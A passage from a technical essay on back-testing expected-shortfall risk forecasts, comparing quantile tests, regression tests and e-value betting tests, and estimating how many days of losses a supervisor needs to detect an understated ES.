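| VaR, α = 0.025 | 9 | 10 |
| Median shortfall, α = 0.025 | 14 | 14 |
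| ES, α = 0.025 | 17 | 36.6 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.9986 | 24 | 208 |

If capital depends on ES and the supervisor tests quantiles, a bank that includes the insurance in its model needs more than twice as much capital as one that leaves it out, and the omission is unlikely to be caught. Over 1,000 days, the insurance adds an average of one loss to the most extreme of four bands, where about six are expected if the model is correct, and the test treats a loss of 500 million the same as one of 20 million. Using eight levels narrows the last band but doesn't limit the size of the losses in it. A ridge test would take the full 500 million into account, but only if the disaster happened during those 1,000 days, and there is a 37% chance that it wouldn't.

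The mismatch can also penalize an honest bank whose capital figure is right, because a quantile test may reject a model whose errors at different levels cancel out in ES. This is less worrying if the supervisor wants a good model of the tail, since the errors may no longer cancel when the portfolio changes.

Median shortfall would end the mismatch, because the supervisor would test the same number used to set capital. But the desk would need no extra capital for the insurance, even if it modelled the risk perfectly. Expectiles would also end the mismatch, but they would require far more capital from the desk than ES does, and the supervisor would have to check a figure that depends almost entirely on an event expected once in 1,000 days.

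## Whether expected shortfall forecasts can be tested without a VaR forecast

People who say ES can't be back-tested accept the same theorems as people who back-test it, but they disagree about what a test may use besides the ES forecast and the loss. The ridge test and the joint score also need the bank's VaR forecast, and Z3 needs the bank's whole predictive distribution.

In *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, Dimitriadis and Bayer (2018) define a back-test of a risk measure as a rule that turns forecasts of that measure and the subsequent losses into a decision. A rule that needs any other input tests something else, such as VaR and ES together. They give two practical reasons for excluding other inputs. A supervisor may not receive the extra forecasts, and an error in one of them may cause a rejection even when the ES forecast is fine. The second reason is the serious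 one. The first is weaker than it looks, because the Basel rules already make banks calculate a 97.5% VaR for every trading desk, though only a 99% VaR for the whole bank.

Felix Moldenhauer and Marcin Pitera, in a 2019 paper also called *Backtesting expected shortfall*, describe claims that ES can or can't be back-tested as "merely subjective expressions rather than scientific facts", since people mean different things by "back-tested". But the question of what each extra input adds to a test has fairly precise answers.

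### A bet against the forecaster

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, treat the test as a series of bets against the bank. VaR is the simplest case. If the VaR forecast is right, the loss exceeds it with probability 2.5%, so a bet that pays 40 for every 1 staked on an exception is fair, because 0.025 × 40 = 1. If exceptions are more frequent than that, the bet favours the bettor. The payoff for each 1 staked is an e-value. In general, an e-value is a number that can't be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are adequate. (The name has nothing to do with the symbol e for the ES forecast.)

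For ES, the payoff depends on the size of the loss:

X = max(L − v, 0) / (α × (e − v))

The numerator is the excess of the loss over VaR. The denominator is the average excess over all days that the bank's two forecasts imply, by the formula that links ES to VaR. If the VaR forecast is right, the expected value of X is

E[X] = (true ES − v) / (e − v)

This is 1 if the ES forecast is right, below 1 if it is too high, and above 1 if it is too low.

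The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a share λ of it each day, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λX. Suppose a bank forecasts a VaR of 2.5 million and an ES of 3.0 million, and the bettor stakes 1%. If the loss is 3.5 million, it exceeds the VaR by 1 million and the denominator of X is 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125 million, so X is 80 and the capital grows by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × 80 = 1.79. On a day without an exception, X is zero and the capital falls by 1%.

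Suppose there is one exception every 40 days. If the loss on those days is always 3.0 million, as the forecast implies, X is 40 and each period of 40 days multiplies the capital by 1.39 × 0.99³⁹ = 0.94. The capital falls to about 0.68 after 250 days. If the loss is always 3.5 million, the forecast is too low and the factor is 1.79 × 0.99³⁹ = 1.21. The capital is about 3.3 after 250 days and reaches 10 after about two years.

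The ridge back-test and the e-value use the same two quantities, α × (e − v) and max(L − v, 0). The ridge back-test subtracts the second from the first, while the e-value divides the second by the first. This division limits the bettor's loss on any day to the amount staked, so the capital can never fall below zero.

A bet of this kind needs a worst case, and the excess over VaR has one because it can't be less than zero. A bet on the mean loss has one only if the bank's possible gains have a known limit, and without that limit no useful e-value for the mean exists. In this respect ES is easier to test than the mean, provided that a VaR forecast comes with it. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) calculates how many days such a test needs. It also extends the method to other statistics that are the minimum expected value of a scoring function, as long as the score has a similar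 floor. For the variance, the e-value is the squared distance of the loss from the forecast mean, divided by the variance forecast.

Wang and colleagues also prove that X is essentially the only choice. Any e-value for VaR and ES that rises with the loss, and whose expected value exceeds 1 whenever the ES forecast is too low, is at most equal to some weighted average of X and 1.

### Why the supervisor may look every day

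An ordinary back-test has a fixed end date, and its false-alarm rate applies to one look at the data. A supervisor who runs a test at the 5% level on each of twelve years has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm against a perfect model. Checking every day and acting as soon as the result seems bad makes a false alarm even more likely.

The bettor's capital doesn't have this problem. If the forecasts are adequate, each day's factor has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened before, so the expected capital never exceeds 1. This holds even if the bettor uses the record to decide when to stop, because no stopping rule can make unfavourable bets profitable on average. A running capital with this property is called an e-process. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as the capital reaches 10. The expected capital at that point is at least 10 times the probability of ever getting there,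 and it is at most 1, so the probability is at most 10%. In general, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality.

The argument does not require losses to be independent between days or to follow a particular distribution, and it still holds if the bank changes its portfolio or model every morning.

Wang and colleagues use thresholds of 2, 5 and 10, roughly corresponding to minor, substantial and strong evidence. The guaranteed limits on false alarms are 50%, 20% and 10%, well above the usual 5%, but the actual rates are usually much lower. In 1,000 simulated records of 500 days, with forecasts from the true model, the capital reached the three thresholds in 11.9%, 1.7% and 0.5% of cases. Ruodu Wang, one of the method's three inventors, suggests using the thresholds as a traffic light with an extra colour, where yellow means monitoring,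 orange an investigation and red a rejection.

### How much to stake

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any rule for choosing the stake, as long as the bettor fixes the stake before seeing the loss. But a bad rule can stop the test from detecting a forecast that is too low. In the example where losses on exception days are always 3.5 million, a stake of 10% multiplies the capital by 8.9 on each exception and by 0.9 on every other day. Over 40 days with one exception, the capital falls to 0.15 of its starting value. If this continues, it shrinks towards zero even though the forecast is too low. The capital grows fastest with a stake of 1/79, or about 1.3%.

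The bettor doesn't know the true distribution, so Wang and colleagues set the stake from past results. Their approximate formula treats each past bet as a bet of 1 and divides the total profit by the total of the squared profits. If the total profit is negative, the stake is zero. The bank that forecast a VaR of 9 million and an ES of 17 million every day had six exceptions, with losses of 10, 12, 12, 14, 14 and 18 million. Its e-values for the year add up to 130, so 250 bets of 1 would have lost 120, and the formula would set the stake against this bank to zero.

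This rule has two versions. GREE uses the past e-values as they were, while GREL recalculates them as if the bank had always made today's forecast. GREL reacts at once if a bank suddenly lowers its forecast. GREE does better if losses and forecasts grow together, for example because the business is expanding. Wang and colleagues recommend GREM, which puts half of the starting capital into each.

A flexible stake also makes the test harder to manipulate. With a fixed stake of 1%, a bank could overstate its risk for two years, have no exceptions, and reduce the capital to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. It could then understate its risk for a long time before the capital recovered. A flexible stake drops to about zero while the bank overstates its risk, so the capital stays near 1. Wang and colleagues suggest setting stakes from a rolling window of 250 or 500 days, so that the cautious years drop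 out of the calculation.

### When the VaR forecast is wrong

The guarantee covers banks whose ES forecast is at least as high as the true ES and whose VaR forecast is exactly right. No bank's VaR forecast is exactly right, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For any VaR forecast v below the ES forecast, the expected e-value is

E[X] = (G(v) − v) / (e − v)

where G(v) is the function from the ridge test that is lowest at the true VaR, where it equals the true ES. Since G(v) is never below the true ES, an ES forecast that is too low always gives an expected e-value above 1. A bank can't hide an understated ES behind a convenient VaR.

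The expected e-value is also above 1 if the ES forecast is right and the VaR forecast is wrong in either direction. For normal losses, it is 1.09 if VaR is 10% too low and 1.22 if VaR is 10% too high. A bank with the right VaR would produce the same expected e-values if it understated ES by 1.3% and 2.9%, respectively. In the ridge test, both VaR errors look like an ES forecast that is about 2% too low. These effects are small, but a test that accumulates evidence for years will eventually detect them.

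Overstating VaR isn't always cautious. If a bank reports 3.0 million for both VaR and ES, it claims the loss can never exceed 3.0 million, and the first larger loss makes the e-value infinite. Wang and colleagues defend this result, since a bank whose true VaR is 2.5 million has a heavier tail than it reported. Overstating VaR is cautious if the bank also overstates the gap between VaR and ES, for example by raising both forecasts by 10%.

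### Why no bet works on the ES forecast alone

A supervisor could test an ES forecast without a VaR forecast by using an e-value that depends only on the ES forecast and the loss. Its expected value would need to be at most 1 whenever the forecast is at or above the true ES, and above 1 whenever the forecast is below it. Acerbi and Szekely's definition of back-testability is stricter, because it also requires the test to detect overstated risk.

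Wang and colleagues prove that no such e-value exists for all distributions. ES has no identification function for the same reason. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, two distributions each have an ES of 1, but their equal mixture has an ES of 1.25. If the bank forecasts 1, the expected e-value is at most 1 under each distribution and therefore also under the mixture, where it should be above 1.

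More generally, such an e-value exists only if the statistic for a mixture of two distributions never exceeds the larger of its values for the two distributions. VaR satisfies this condition, but ES and all other spectral risk measures except the mean do not.

Combining many days in a cleverer way doesn't help, because in the coin example a correct forecaster and a wrong one produce the same kind of record, no matter how many days it covers.

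A valid bet can still be made using only the ES forecast. ES is never below VaR, so if the ES forecast is adequate, the loss exceeds it with probability at most α, and a bet that pays 40 when the loss exceeds the forecast is never favourable to the bettor. But Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, point out that larger losses beyond the forecast can raise ES without raising this probability. For normal losses, the bet becomes favourable only when the ES forecast is more than 16% too low. In the example with 200 scenarios, where the true ES is 17 million, a bank could report 9.1 million indefinitely without the bet becoming favourable, because only five scenarios exceed that figure.

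### Why an estimated VaR isn't good enough

The obvious remedy is for the supervisor to estimate VaR from past losses and put the estimate into the formula for X. Wang and Yu show that this breaks the guarantee. If the ES forecast is exactly right and the estimate v isn't, the expected e-value is

E[X] = 1 + (G(v) − true ES) / (e − v)

which is above 1 whether the estimate is too high or too low. It doesn't matter that the estimate comes from an independent sample, or that it is right on average, because the errors don't cancel. With normal losses and an estimate that is 10% too high, a stake of 1% raises the expected capital against a perfect ES forecaster to about 1.7 after 250 days. If the error persists and the stake is small enough, the capital will eventually pass any threshold.

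The formula is the same whether the bank or the supervisor supplies the wrong VaR. If the bank supplied it, a rejection means the supervisor has found an error by the bank, even if the error isn't in the ES forecast, whereas the bank may have made no error if the supervisor supplied it.

### Treating the days as alike

A test of ES without a VaR forecast therefore needs an assumption that rules out the coin example. Moldenhauer and Pitera make the simplest one, that the daily amounts e − L by which the ES forecast covered the loss are draws from one distribution, at least in the tail. Their test sorts the days from the lowest e − L to the highest and counts how many of the worst days it can add up before the total stops being negative.

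The bank in the earlier example forecast an ES of 17 million. If its six largest losses were 31, 14, 14, 12, 12 and 10 million, the worst day has a shortfall of 14 million and the next four have surpluses of 3, 3, 5 and 5 million. The running totals are −14, −11, −8, −3 and +2, so the count is 4.

A correct model at α = 0.025 should have a count of 6 or 7 in 250 days. A count of 12 is about 5% of the days, which suggests that the bank's 2.5% ES is really a 5% ES. Moldenhauer and Pitera start the amber zone at 12 and the red zone at 25. Like the Basel thresholds for VaR, these correspond to tail probabilities about two and four times the nominal level. The false alarm rate depends only a little on the shape of the tail. A correct model falls outside the green zone in 7.1% of years if losses are normal and in 10.6% if they follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

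If only the volatility changes from day to day, the test can divide each amount by the day's ES forecast, which puts calm and volatile days on the same scale. This doesn't help if the shape of the distribution changes. On the desk that holds shares on some days and sells disaster insurance on others, a forecaster who always reports an ES of 17 million is right every day. But in the long run, the amounts on the worst 4.3% of days add up to zero, instead of those on the worst 2.5%. That is about 11 days a year, almost enough for an amber result.

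### Letting the ES forecast stand in for VaR

Dimitriadis and Bayer start from a test that economists have long used for forecasts of the mean, which fits a line through the outcomes as a function of the forecasts. For ES, the line is

true ES = a + b × e

If the ES forecasts are right, the regression line has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1, and the test rejects the forecasts if the estimates are too far from these values. Since ES has no scoring function of its own, the test fits this line together with one for VaR, using the joint score. In one version, the VaR line uses the bank's VaR forecasts. The strict version uses the ES forecasts in both lines, so it needs no VaR forecasts. A third version fixes b at 1 and tests only a. It also needs only ES forecasts, and it is the only one of the three that can test for understated risk alone.

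The strict version assumes that VaR is a linear function of the ES forecast. This holds exactly if only volatility changes, since VaR is then a fixed share of ES (84% for normal losses with a mean of zero). The assumption is false for the desk with shares and insurance, whose VaR changes while its ES stays the same. The method would compare the desk's forecasts with the ES of the pooled losses, which is higher, so the forecasts would appear too low.

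Dimitriadis and Bayer adjusted the test to allow for errors in the VaR line and simulated several processes that break the assumption. The false-alarm rates hardly changed. The tests also had more power than McNeil and Frey's and Nolde and Ziegel's in almost every simulation, and they detected forecasts made for the wrong probability level, which the older tests sometimes missed completely. This is good evidence for assets that behave like shares. But the simulated processes changed gradually, and a desk that switches strategy overnight would be a harder case. The false-alarm rate is also approximate, and it applies only when the test is run once, at the end of a fixed period.

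### Taking the worst case over possible VaR paths

Wang and Yu keep the bet and its guarantee, which holds at any time. They run a separate bet for each candidate VaR forecast and count only the lowest capital. If the true VaR is among the candidates and the ES forecasts are adequate, the bet that uses the true VaR has at most a 10% probability of ever reaching a capital of 10. The lowest capital can't be higher than that bet's capital, so the same limit applies to it.

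If all losses come from one distribution, each candidate for the VaR is a single number. Wang and Yu use the first 200 losses to find a level that has at most a 0.1% chance of being above the true VaR, and then try every VaR from that level up to the ES forecast. They take the lowest capital across these candidates, cap it at 40, and divide it by 1.04 to account for the small chance that the level is above the true VaR.

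Real losses don't come from one distribution, so the main version uses an AR-GARCH model, a standard description of share returns in which the expected loss and the volatility both depend on the recent past:

- expected loss m = c × yesterday's loss
- variance s² = (1 − a − b) + a × (yesterday's surprise)² + b × yesterday's variance
- VaR = m + s × z

Yesterday's surprise is the difference between yesterday's loss and its expected value. Given a, b, c, z and a starting variance, past losses determine the VaR for every day. Wang and Yu try a large grid of these values, using the same stakes for every candidate. They make no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution beyond VaR, and that shape may change from day to day. But one fixed set of values must give the true VaR throughout, and the ES forecast must stay at least a small distance above that VaR, so that the formula for X doesn't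 divide by a number close to zero.

Wang and Yu simulated 1,000 records from such a model, each with 200 days to set the stakes and 500 days of monitoring. The table shows the percentage of records in which the capital reached 5. "Same bets, true VaR" uses the same stakes as the test without VaR but adds the correct VaR for each day. The regression is Dimitriadis and Bayer's one-sided test at the 20% level, applied once at the end.

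| Shocks | ES forecast | Without VaR | Same bets, true VaR | GREM, true VaR | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% too low | 42 | 68 | 44 | 54 |
| Normal | Right | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal | 10% too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 10% too low | 12 | 18 | 7 | 16 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | Right | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 10% too high | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

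The test has much less power when VaR is unknown. With normal shocks, the bettor who knows VaR detects the understated forecast in 68% of records, compared with 42% for the test that has to allow for every candidate value. At a threshold of 10, the figures are 54% and 28%, and most of the difference comes from not knowing z. The test without VaR does about as well as GREM, or better, even though GREM has the true VaR. This is because the two set their stakes differently and GREM starts with no history to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that the VaR forecast is worthless.

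The calculation searches a grid, so it can miss a candidate with lower capital than any on the grid. Halving the grid spacing reversed a detection in fewer than 1% of the simulated records.

Wang and Yu also tested forecasts for the NASDAQ Composite from January 2005 to December 2021. The forecasts came from AR-GARCH models with different assumptions about the shocks, refitted every day to the last 500 losses. The table shows the trading day on which the capital reached 10. In this test, GREM uses the forecaster's own VaR.

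| Forecast | Without VaR | GREM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks | 363 (June 2006) | 541 (February 2007) |
| Student t shocks | 363 (June 2006) | 541 (February 2007) |
| Skewed t shocks | 541 (February 2007) | 2,590 (April 2015) |
| Skewed t shocks, ES raised by 10% | Never | Never |
| Distribution of the last 500 losses | 764 (January 2008) | 934 (September 2008) |

The last forecast had the highest average ES of the five, 3.66% of the index's value, but still failed, presumably because it rose too slowly when markets became volatile. The dates depend on details of the method. In Wang and colleagues' run, GREM reached 10 against the normal forecasts on day 713, not day 541.

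Surprisingly, the test with less information rejects sooner. Its stakes may have been better, as they were in the simulations, or the assumption may be wrong, in which case some of the early rejections could be false alarms. The assumption requires one fixed set of AR-GARCH values to describe the index's VaR through 17 years that included the financial crisis and the pandemic, while the forecasters refitted their models every day. Wang and Yu say that the rejections count as evidence of understated ES only if the assumption holds.

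The assumption is even harder to defend for a trading book. Past losses are a poor guide to tomorrow's VaR if the desk changed its positions this afternoon, and the forecaster who sees the coin in the earlier example is in the same situation. Wang and Yu show that the method also works with any other list of VaR paths fixed in advance, as long as one of them is right throughout. A supervisor could therefore add paths that take account of the desk's positions. But someone would have to calculate those paths from the bank's records every day, which means making the VaR forecast that the test was meant to avoid.

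## How much data it takes to detect an understated risk

With or without a VaR forecast, a supervisor has to wait for losses that exceed VaR, because they provide almost all the information used in tests of ES. At α = 0.025, a trading year has about six days with such losses.

### Six days a year

Suppose the VaR forecast is exactly right, and the supervisor only wants to know whether the average excess over VaR is as large as forecast. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of one observation divided by the square root of the number of observations. The table shows the results for normal losses and for t-distributed losses with three degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 1.

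| | Normal | t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| ES | 2.34 | 2.91 |
| Average excess over VaR | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Standard deviation of one excess | 0.34 | 1.80 |
| Standard error over 6.25 exceptions | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Standard error as a share of ES | 6% | 25% |

An ES forecast that is 10% too low misses by 0.23 in the normal case, which is 1.7 standard errors. In the heavy-tailed case it misses by 0.29, only 0.4 standard errors. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore catch the error in about half of all years with normal losses and in about 11% with heavy tails. To catch it 80% of the time, the supervisor would need about 530 days in the first case and about 9,400 in the second, or 38 years. (These figures treat the average excess as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for a handful of heavy-tailed losses.)

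The number of exceptions also varies from year to year. Including that variation, as the realised ES from the ridge test does, raises the standard error after one year to 9% of the true ES for normal losses and 29% for heavy-tailed losses.

Three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a tail index of 3, isn't absurdly pessimistic. Davis estimated an even heavier tail for weekly falls in the FTSE 100, with an index of 2.35. At an index of 2 or below, the standard deviation of the excess is infinite and the calculation no longer works.

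### Different tests on the same losses

Wang and Yu ran several kinds of test on the same simulated losses, so the effect of the method can be separated from the effect of the tail. They drew 1,000 records of independent losses from each of the two distributions. The ES forecast, at α = 0.025, was 10% too low, and they monitored it for 250, 500 or 1,000 days. The table shows the percentage of records in which each test detected the error and, in brackets, the percentage in which it rejected a correct forecast. The e-tests reject when the bettor's capital reaches 10, which limits false alarms to 10%. The regression is Dimitriadis and Bayer's test, applied once at the end at the 10% level.

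| Losses | Days | GREE, true VaR | Without VaR | Same bets, true VaR | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 10 (0) | 11 (0) | 30 (0) | 20 (1) |
| Normal | 500 | 32 (0) | 32 (0) | 57 (1) | 58 (4) |
| Normal | 1,000 | 67 (1) | 60 (1) | 84 (2) | 85 (6) |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 250 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | 4 (1) | 2 (1) |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 500 | 3 (1) | 5 (1) | 8 (2) | 9 (2) |
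| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 6 (2) | 9 (2) | 14 (3) | 21 (4) |

How heavy the tail of the losses is affects detection much more than which test is used. With 1,000 days of data, the weakest test on normal losses detects the understated risk almost three times as often as the best test on heavy-tailed losses. With one year of data, no test detects it in more than 30% of records, even when losses are normal, and the test that reaches 30% uses the true VaR, which no supervisor knows.

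Dimitriadis and Bayer compared tests in two ways, because a test's power against one bad model doesn't show how small an error it can detect. First they ran the tests on forecasts from historical simulation, a simple model that estimates VaR and ES from past losses. Then they distorted the true model one parameter at a time, by increasing amounts, to get a curve of power against the size of the error.

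Comparative tests have the same shortage of data, and they can also favour the worse model. Bauer simulated forecasts at levels from 1% to 10% and found that a Diebold-Mariano test sometimes did so with statistical significance at the 1% and 2.5% levels with up to two years of data. As the earlier joint-score example showed, a model that understates ES scores slightly better on every quiet day. Only the few days with large losses count against it, so it wins if the record happens to contain none of them. Bauer concludes that reliable comparisons at these levels take several years of data, during which the market may change. With two or more years of data, scoring VaR and ES together gave more power than scoring VaR alone.

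### What it costs to stop at any time

The 10% limit on false alarms has to hold for any loss distribution and for monitoring that never ends. The threshold is therefore stricter than ordinary cases require, and the e-tests in the table had false alarm rates far below 10%.

Much of the gap between the e-tests and the regression disappears when their actual false-alarm rates are similar. Over 500 days of normal losses, GREE reaches a capital of 2 against the understated forecast in 72% of records and against the correct one in 11%. The regression at the 20% level rejects the understated forecast in 74% of records and the correct one in 13%. GREE therefore detects the understatement about as often as the regression, although it also uses the true VaR. With heavy-tailed losses the regression still does better, detecting the understatement in 29% of records against 20% for GREE when both have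 a false-alarm rate of 10%.

A supervisor can therefore gain power by lowering the threshold and giving up part of the guarantee. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend Glenn Shafer's rule, which sets the threshold at 1/√q − 1 for a false-alarm rate of about q. For q = 5%, the threshold is 3.5 instead of 20. In their simulations of correct forecasts at α = 0.01, the capital reached 3.5 within 1,000 days in 3.7% of records for normal losses and 3.1% for t-distributed losses with five degrees of freedom.

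At a threshold of 3.5, however, the proof guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 29%. Oestmann and Dickhaus checked the rule over 1,000 days, but some of their detection times run to 6,000 days, or about 24 years. The chance of a false alarm grows with longer monitoring, so over 24 years it would be higher than 3.7%.

Keeping the full 5% guarantee takes about two thirds more data. For normal losses at α = 0.05, with VaR and ES both forecast 10% too low, reaching 80% power takes 974 days at a threshold of 3.5 and 1,610 days at a threshold of 20, which keeps the guarantee.

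Being able to stop early also reduces the number of days needed. Suppose all losses beyond VaR have the same size, and the bank forecasts half the true excess. At α = 0.05 and a threshold of 3.5, Oestmann and Dickhaus calculate that a supervisor who looks only on the last day needs 339 days for 80% power. When they simulated a supervisor who stops as soon as the capital crosses the threshold, 216 days were enough.

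### How long e-back-tests take

Oestmann and Dickhaus tested GREM, the recommended mixture of the two staking rules, on many kinds of simulated understatement at α = 0.05 and α = 0.01. The Basel level of 0.025 lies between the two. The table shows the number of days needed for 80% power at a threshold of 3.5.

| Error in the forecast | True losses | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR and ES both 20% too low | Normal | 197 | 384 |
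| VaR and ES both 20% too low | t, 5 degrees of freedom | 491 | 1,371 |
| VaR and ES both 10% too low | Normal | 974 | 1,708 |
| VaR and ES both 10% too low | t, 5 degrees of freedom | 2,446 | over 6,000 |
| VaR right, gap between VaR and ES half its true size | Normal | 722 | 3,670 |
| VaR right, gap between VaR and ES half its true size | t, 5 degrees of freedom | 867 | 4,406 |
| Normal model with the right variance | t, 5 degrees of freedom | 3,058 | 1,218 |

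If a bank's forecasts of both measures are 20% too low, a back-test can be expected to detect the error within about one to six years, depending on the tail and the level. Halving the error multiplies the time by four or more.

For normal losses, halving the gap between VaR and ES lowers ES by only 10% at α = 0.05 and 6% at α = 0.01. Oestmann and Dickhaus found that the time to detection depends mainly on how far the ES forecast is from the true ES, and much less on whether the VaR forecast is also wrong.

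In the last row, unlike the others, detection is faster at the stricter level. A normal model with the right variance understates the ES of these t-distributed losses by 8% at α = 0.05 but by 23% at α = 0.01, and the larger error outweighs the smaller number of exceptions. A bank that assumes normal shocks could therefore use an ES forecast that is 23% too low for nearly five years before a supervisor has an 80% chance of detecting the error.

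The best case, in which all losses beyond VaR have the same size, shows where these long times come from. Let r be the forecast gap between VaR and ES as a share of the true gap. With the stake that makes the capital grow fastest, each exception multiplies the capital by 1/r. In the earlier example with losses of 3.5 million on every exception day, r was one half, so each exception would double the capital. Every other day reduces it slightly. The number of days needed is then roughly proportional to

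1 / (α × (1 − r)²)

If an ES forecast is 10% too low but the VaR is right, r is 0.38 for normal losses and 0.73 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the gap between VaR and ES is much wider for the heavy tail. Detecting the error therefore takes about five times as many days with the heavy tail, and longer still once the variation in the size of its losses is counted.

Oestmann and Dickhaus use this best case as the minimum number of days to plan for, and they prove that there is no maximum. For any number of days and any factor, some loss distribution has a true ES that exceeds the forecast by that factor, and the test would almost certainly miss it. Such a distribution puts the missing risk into a loss so rare that it probably won't occur during the test, as with the desk that sold disaster insurance.

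### What distorts the results in practice

The detection times assume a constant error, independent losses and forecasts that don't depend on estimates from the same market. Real trading books violate all three assumptions.

**Clustered volatility.** A model that reacts too slowly understates risk in bursts and overstates it in between. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated normal losses whose variance rises and falls in a 500-day cycle. Their forecaster assumes a constant standard deviation of 0.8, while the true one moves between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 days, GREM's capital reached 9 in 10% of records. GREM sets its stakes from the whole record, so it stakes too little while risk is understated and loses much of its gain while risk is overstated. A version that sets its stakes from the last 50 days reached 9 in 38% of records. The short window performed almost as well when the error was constant,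 so it seems a reasonable default for a trading book.

Even with the short window, detection can take thousands of days. In another simulation, returns had changing volatility and skewed, heavy-tailed shocks, and the forecaster left out part of the volatility model. At α = 0.05 and a threshold of 3.5, the 50-day version needed between 2,529 and 4,470 days for 80% power, depending on which part was missing.

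Even a bank with the right kind of model has to estimate its parameters, and this tends to make its ES forecast too low. ES is the lowest value of the function G(v) from the ridge test. A bank that estimates G from a sample and takes the lowest value will, on average, understate ES, because the minimum tends to fall at thresholds where the sample happened to be mild. With 250 past losses at α = 0.025, the bias is about 1.4% of ES for normal losses and 2% for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Errors in the estimated VaR lower the ridge test's result by about the same amount again. These biases hardly matter in one year, when the standard error is 9% or 29%, but in an e-process that runs for decades they will eventually add up to evidence against the bank.

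*Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) found that biased estimators of VaR and ES perform badly in back-tests. Large models make the problem worse. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) studied ES models that select from many possible predictors, using a back-test designed to cancel most of the effect of estimation error. Even so, in one set of simulations the test rejected correct models 7% to 15.5% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%, so some of its apparent power against wrong models is due to false alarms. The test also had limited power to detect a missing predictor when the quantity it checked, the square of the fitted ES, was only weakly related to that predictor.

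The capital rules use ES over ten days or more, but a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, which gives 0.6 expected exceptions at α = 0.025. Using every possible starting day gives 241 ten-day losses, but neighbouring ones share nine of their ten days. A single large daily loss can affect up to ten of them, so exceptions cluster and their number no longer follows a binomial distribution. The 241 overlapping periods estimate the average loss about as precisely as the 25 separate ones. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) examines ES estimates from overlapping samples separately from those based on independent samples, because the trading-book rules call for overlapping samples.

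Most tests scale each day's loss by that day's forecast, so a change in position size does little harm. A change in the sign of the forecast error does more harm. Wang and Yu simulated a bank that overstates ES by 10% for 300 days and then understates it by 10% for 500 days, as might happen when a desk moves into a product that its model handles badly, or when a bank games the test. With normal shocks, GREM's capital reached 10 during the second period in 14% of simulations, compared with 26% when the bank understated ES from the start. The rate was lower because the test's capital and stakes had shrunk during the first period.

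### Which disagreements the numbers settle

Emmer and colleagues thought that validating ES takes more data than validating VaR, while Kerkhof and Melenberg found ES no harder to test. The table uses the same arithmetic to compare the two at α = 0.025. It shows roughly how many days a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecast that is 10% too low. The VaR test counts exceptions, and the ES test uses the average excess, assuming the VaR forecast is correct.

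| Forecast 10% too low | Normal | t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 920 days | 3,200 days |
| ES | 530 days | 9,400 days |

Both sides can be right, depending on how heavy the tail is. With normal losses, a 10% error in ES means the bank has forecast less than 40% of the true gap beyond VaR, which a back-test detects quickly. With heavy tails, the same error is a modest share of a large and very variable gap, and detecting it takes about three times as long as detecting the error in VaR. Trading losses usually have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so Emmer and colleagues' warning is the safer guide for a bank.

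An ES forecast can still be checked, given enough data. Four years of data are enough to catch a 10% understatement most of the time if the tail is thin, and can reveal errors of 20% or more if the tail is moderately heavy. The one year used under the Basel rules is too short for either. With only six exceptions to work from, absolute tests, comparative tests and e-tests all miss a 10% error in most years, so a supervisor with one year of data gains little by choosing among them.

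The numbers leave open who should bear the cost of that uncertainty, which regulators decide when they choose the null hypothesis.

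## What the dispute means for monitoring other forecasts

Bank supervisors have to judge risk forecasts without ever learning the right answer, and so do people who check a weather service's chance of rain, a central bank's inflation forecast, or a hospital's prediction of how long each new patient will stay. In each case, whether a record of outcomes can expose a wrong forecast depends largely on which statistic the forecaster reports.

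### What a monitor needs for each statistic

A monitor can check forecasts of a mean, a quantile or the probability of an event using only those forecasts and the outcomes. Checking variance or ES also requires one additional forecast from the same forecaster, and checking skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, requires two. For the mode of a continuous quantity, no finite number of additional forecasts is enough.

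In the table, y is the outcome, and I is 1 if the event or exception happens and 0 otherwise. If all the forecasts listed in a table row are right, the quantity in that row's last column has an expected value of zero.

| Statistic | Companion forecasts | Quantity to average |
|---|---|---|
| Event probability, p | None | p − I |
| Mean, m | None | m − y |
| Quantile (VaR), v | None | α − I |
| Variance, s | Mean | s − (y − m)² |
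| ES, e | VaR | α(e − v) − max(y − v, 0) |
| Skewness, g | Mean and variance | g − ((y − m)/√s)³ |
| Mode of a continuous quantity | No finite list is enough | None |

Quantiles keep the advantage that Acerbi and Szekely point out, because the forecasts alone determine how far the average can stray from zero by chance. Event probabilities share this advantage because each one fully specifies the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome.

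Some companion forecasts also have to be much more accurate than others. Small errors in the mean forecast hardly affect the variance check, which has the same ridge property as the ES test, but they do affect the skewness check. For a symmetric distribution, the correct skewness forecast is 0, but if the mean forecast is a tenth of a standard deviation too high, the measured skewness will be about −0.3.

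### The mode

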